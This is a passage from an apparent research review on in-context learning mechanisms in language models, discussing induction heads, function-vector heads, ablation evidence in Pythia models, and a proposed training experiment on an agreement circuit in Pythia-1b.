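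The interventions on the initial weights provide causal evidence about which frequencies survive. Together with the effect of extra dimensions, they make competition plausible. But the losing frequencies mostly start as random traces and fade without solving the task, so they aren't transient mechanisms. They are also all versions of the same solution, not different strategies.

### Why help is hard to test in a language model

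The claim that one strategy causally helps another has the least support outside the Omniglot network. It is hard to test, partly because the Pythia checkpoints that Wang and colleagues used are about 8,000 to 9,000 steps apart, while induction heads form at around step 1,000. Any help the heads received would already be over by the first checkpoint. More checkpoints would show the order of events in more detail, but testing for help also requires new training runs, which are expensive for models of this size. Şahin and colleagues used nearly 42 billion tokens for each of their main runs.

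Language models also lack tests that separate strategies as cleanly as the CIWL and Flip tests do. Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model scored 39.2 percent on tasks about whole sentences when the right answer could appear among the examples, but 4.7 percent when it could not. A researcher using only the first kind of prompt would have mistaken copying for a more general ability. Another common measure of ICL compares a model's loss early and late in a long text. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of their larger models, this measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, while accuracy on tasks with examples depended more on function-vector heads.

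The average effect of a group of heads can also be misleading. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The two effects can nearly cancel, so a small average doesn't mean that the individual heads have little effect. Some heads that suppress the right answer in one task support it in another.

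Overlap between strategies makes it difficult to block just one. Previous-token heads are an obvious target for blocking induction, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine of them from three trained models reduced accuracy on an induction test to almost zero. This is only modest evidence, because the intact models scored between 1 and 5 percent on that test, and in one of them removing random heads was nearly as harmful. More importantly, these heads have other uses. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy at continuing an ordered series by 28.0 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 57.6 in OLMoE. If researchers blocked such heads during training and a second strategy then failed to form, they couldn't tell whether it depended on induction or only on the same heads.

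The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b may be the most practical place to start, since the two routes and many of their shared neurons are already known. Researchers could resume training from step 2,000 with head 7 in layer 15 disabled and follow the head in layer 13. If the layer-13 head took over sooner than in an ordinary run, the two routes would be competing. If it took over later, the early route would have been helping it. Most of the change happens before step 18,000, so the experiment would need only a fraction of a full training run. To test whether the later route helps the early one form, as in the Omniglot network, researchers could train from the initial weights with the layer-13 head disabled and check whether the layer-15 route formed more slowly.
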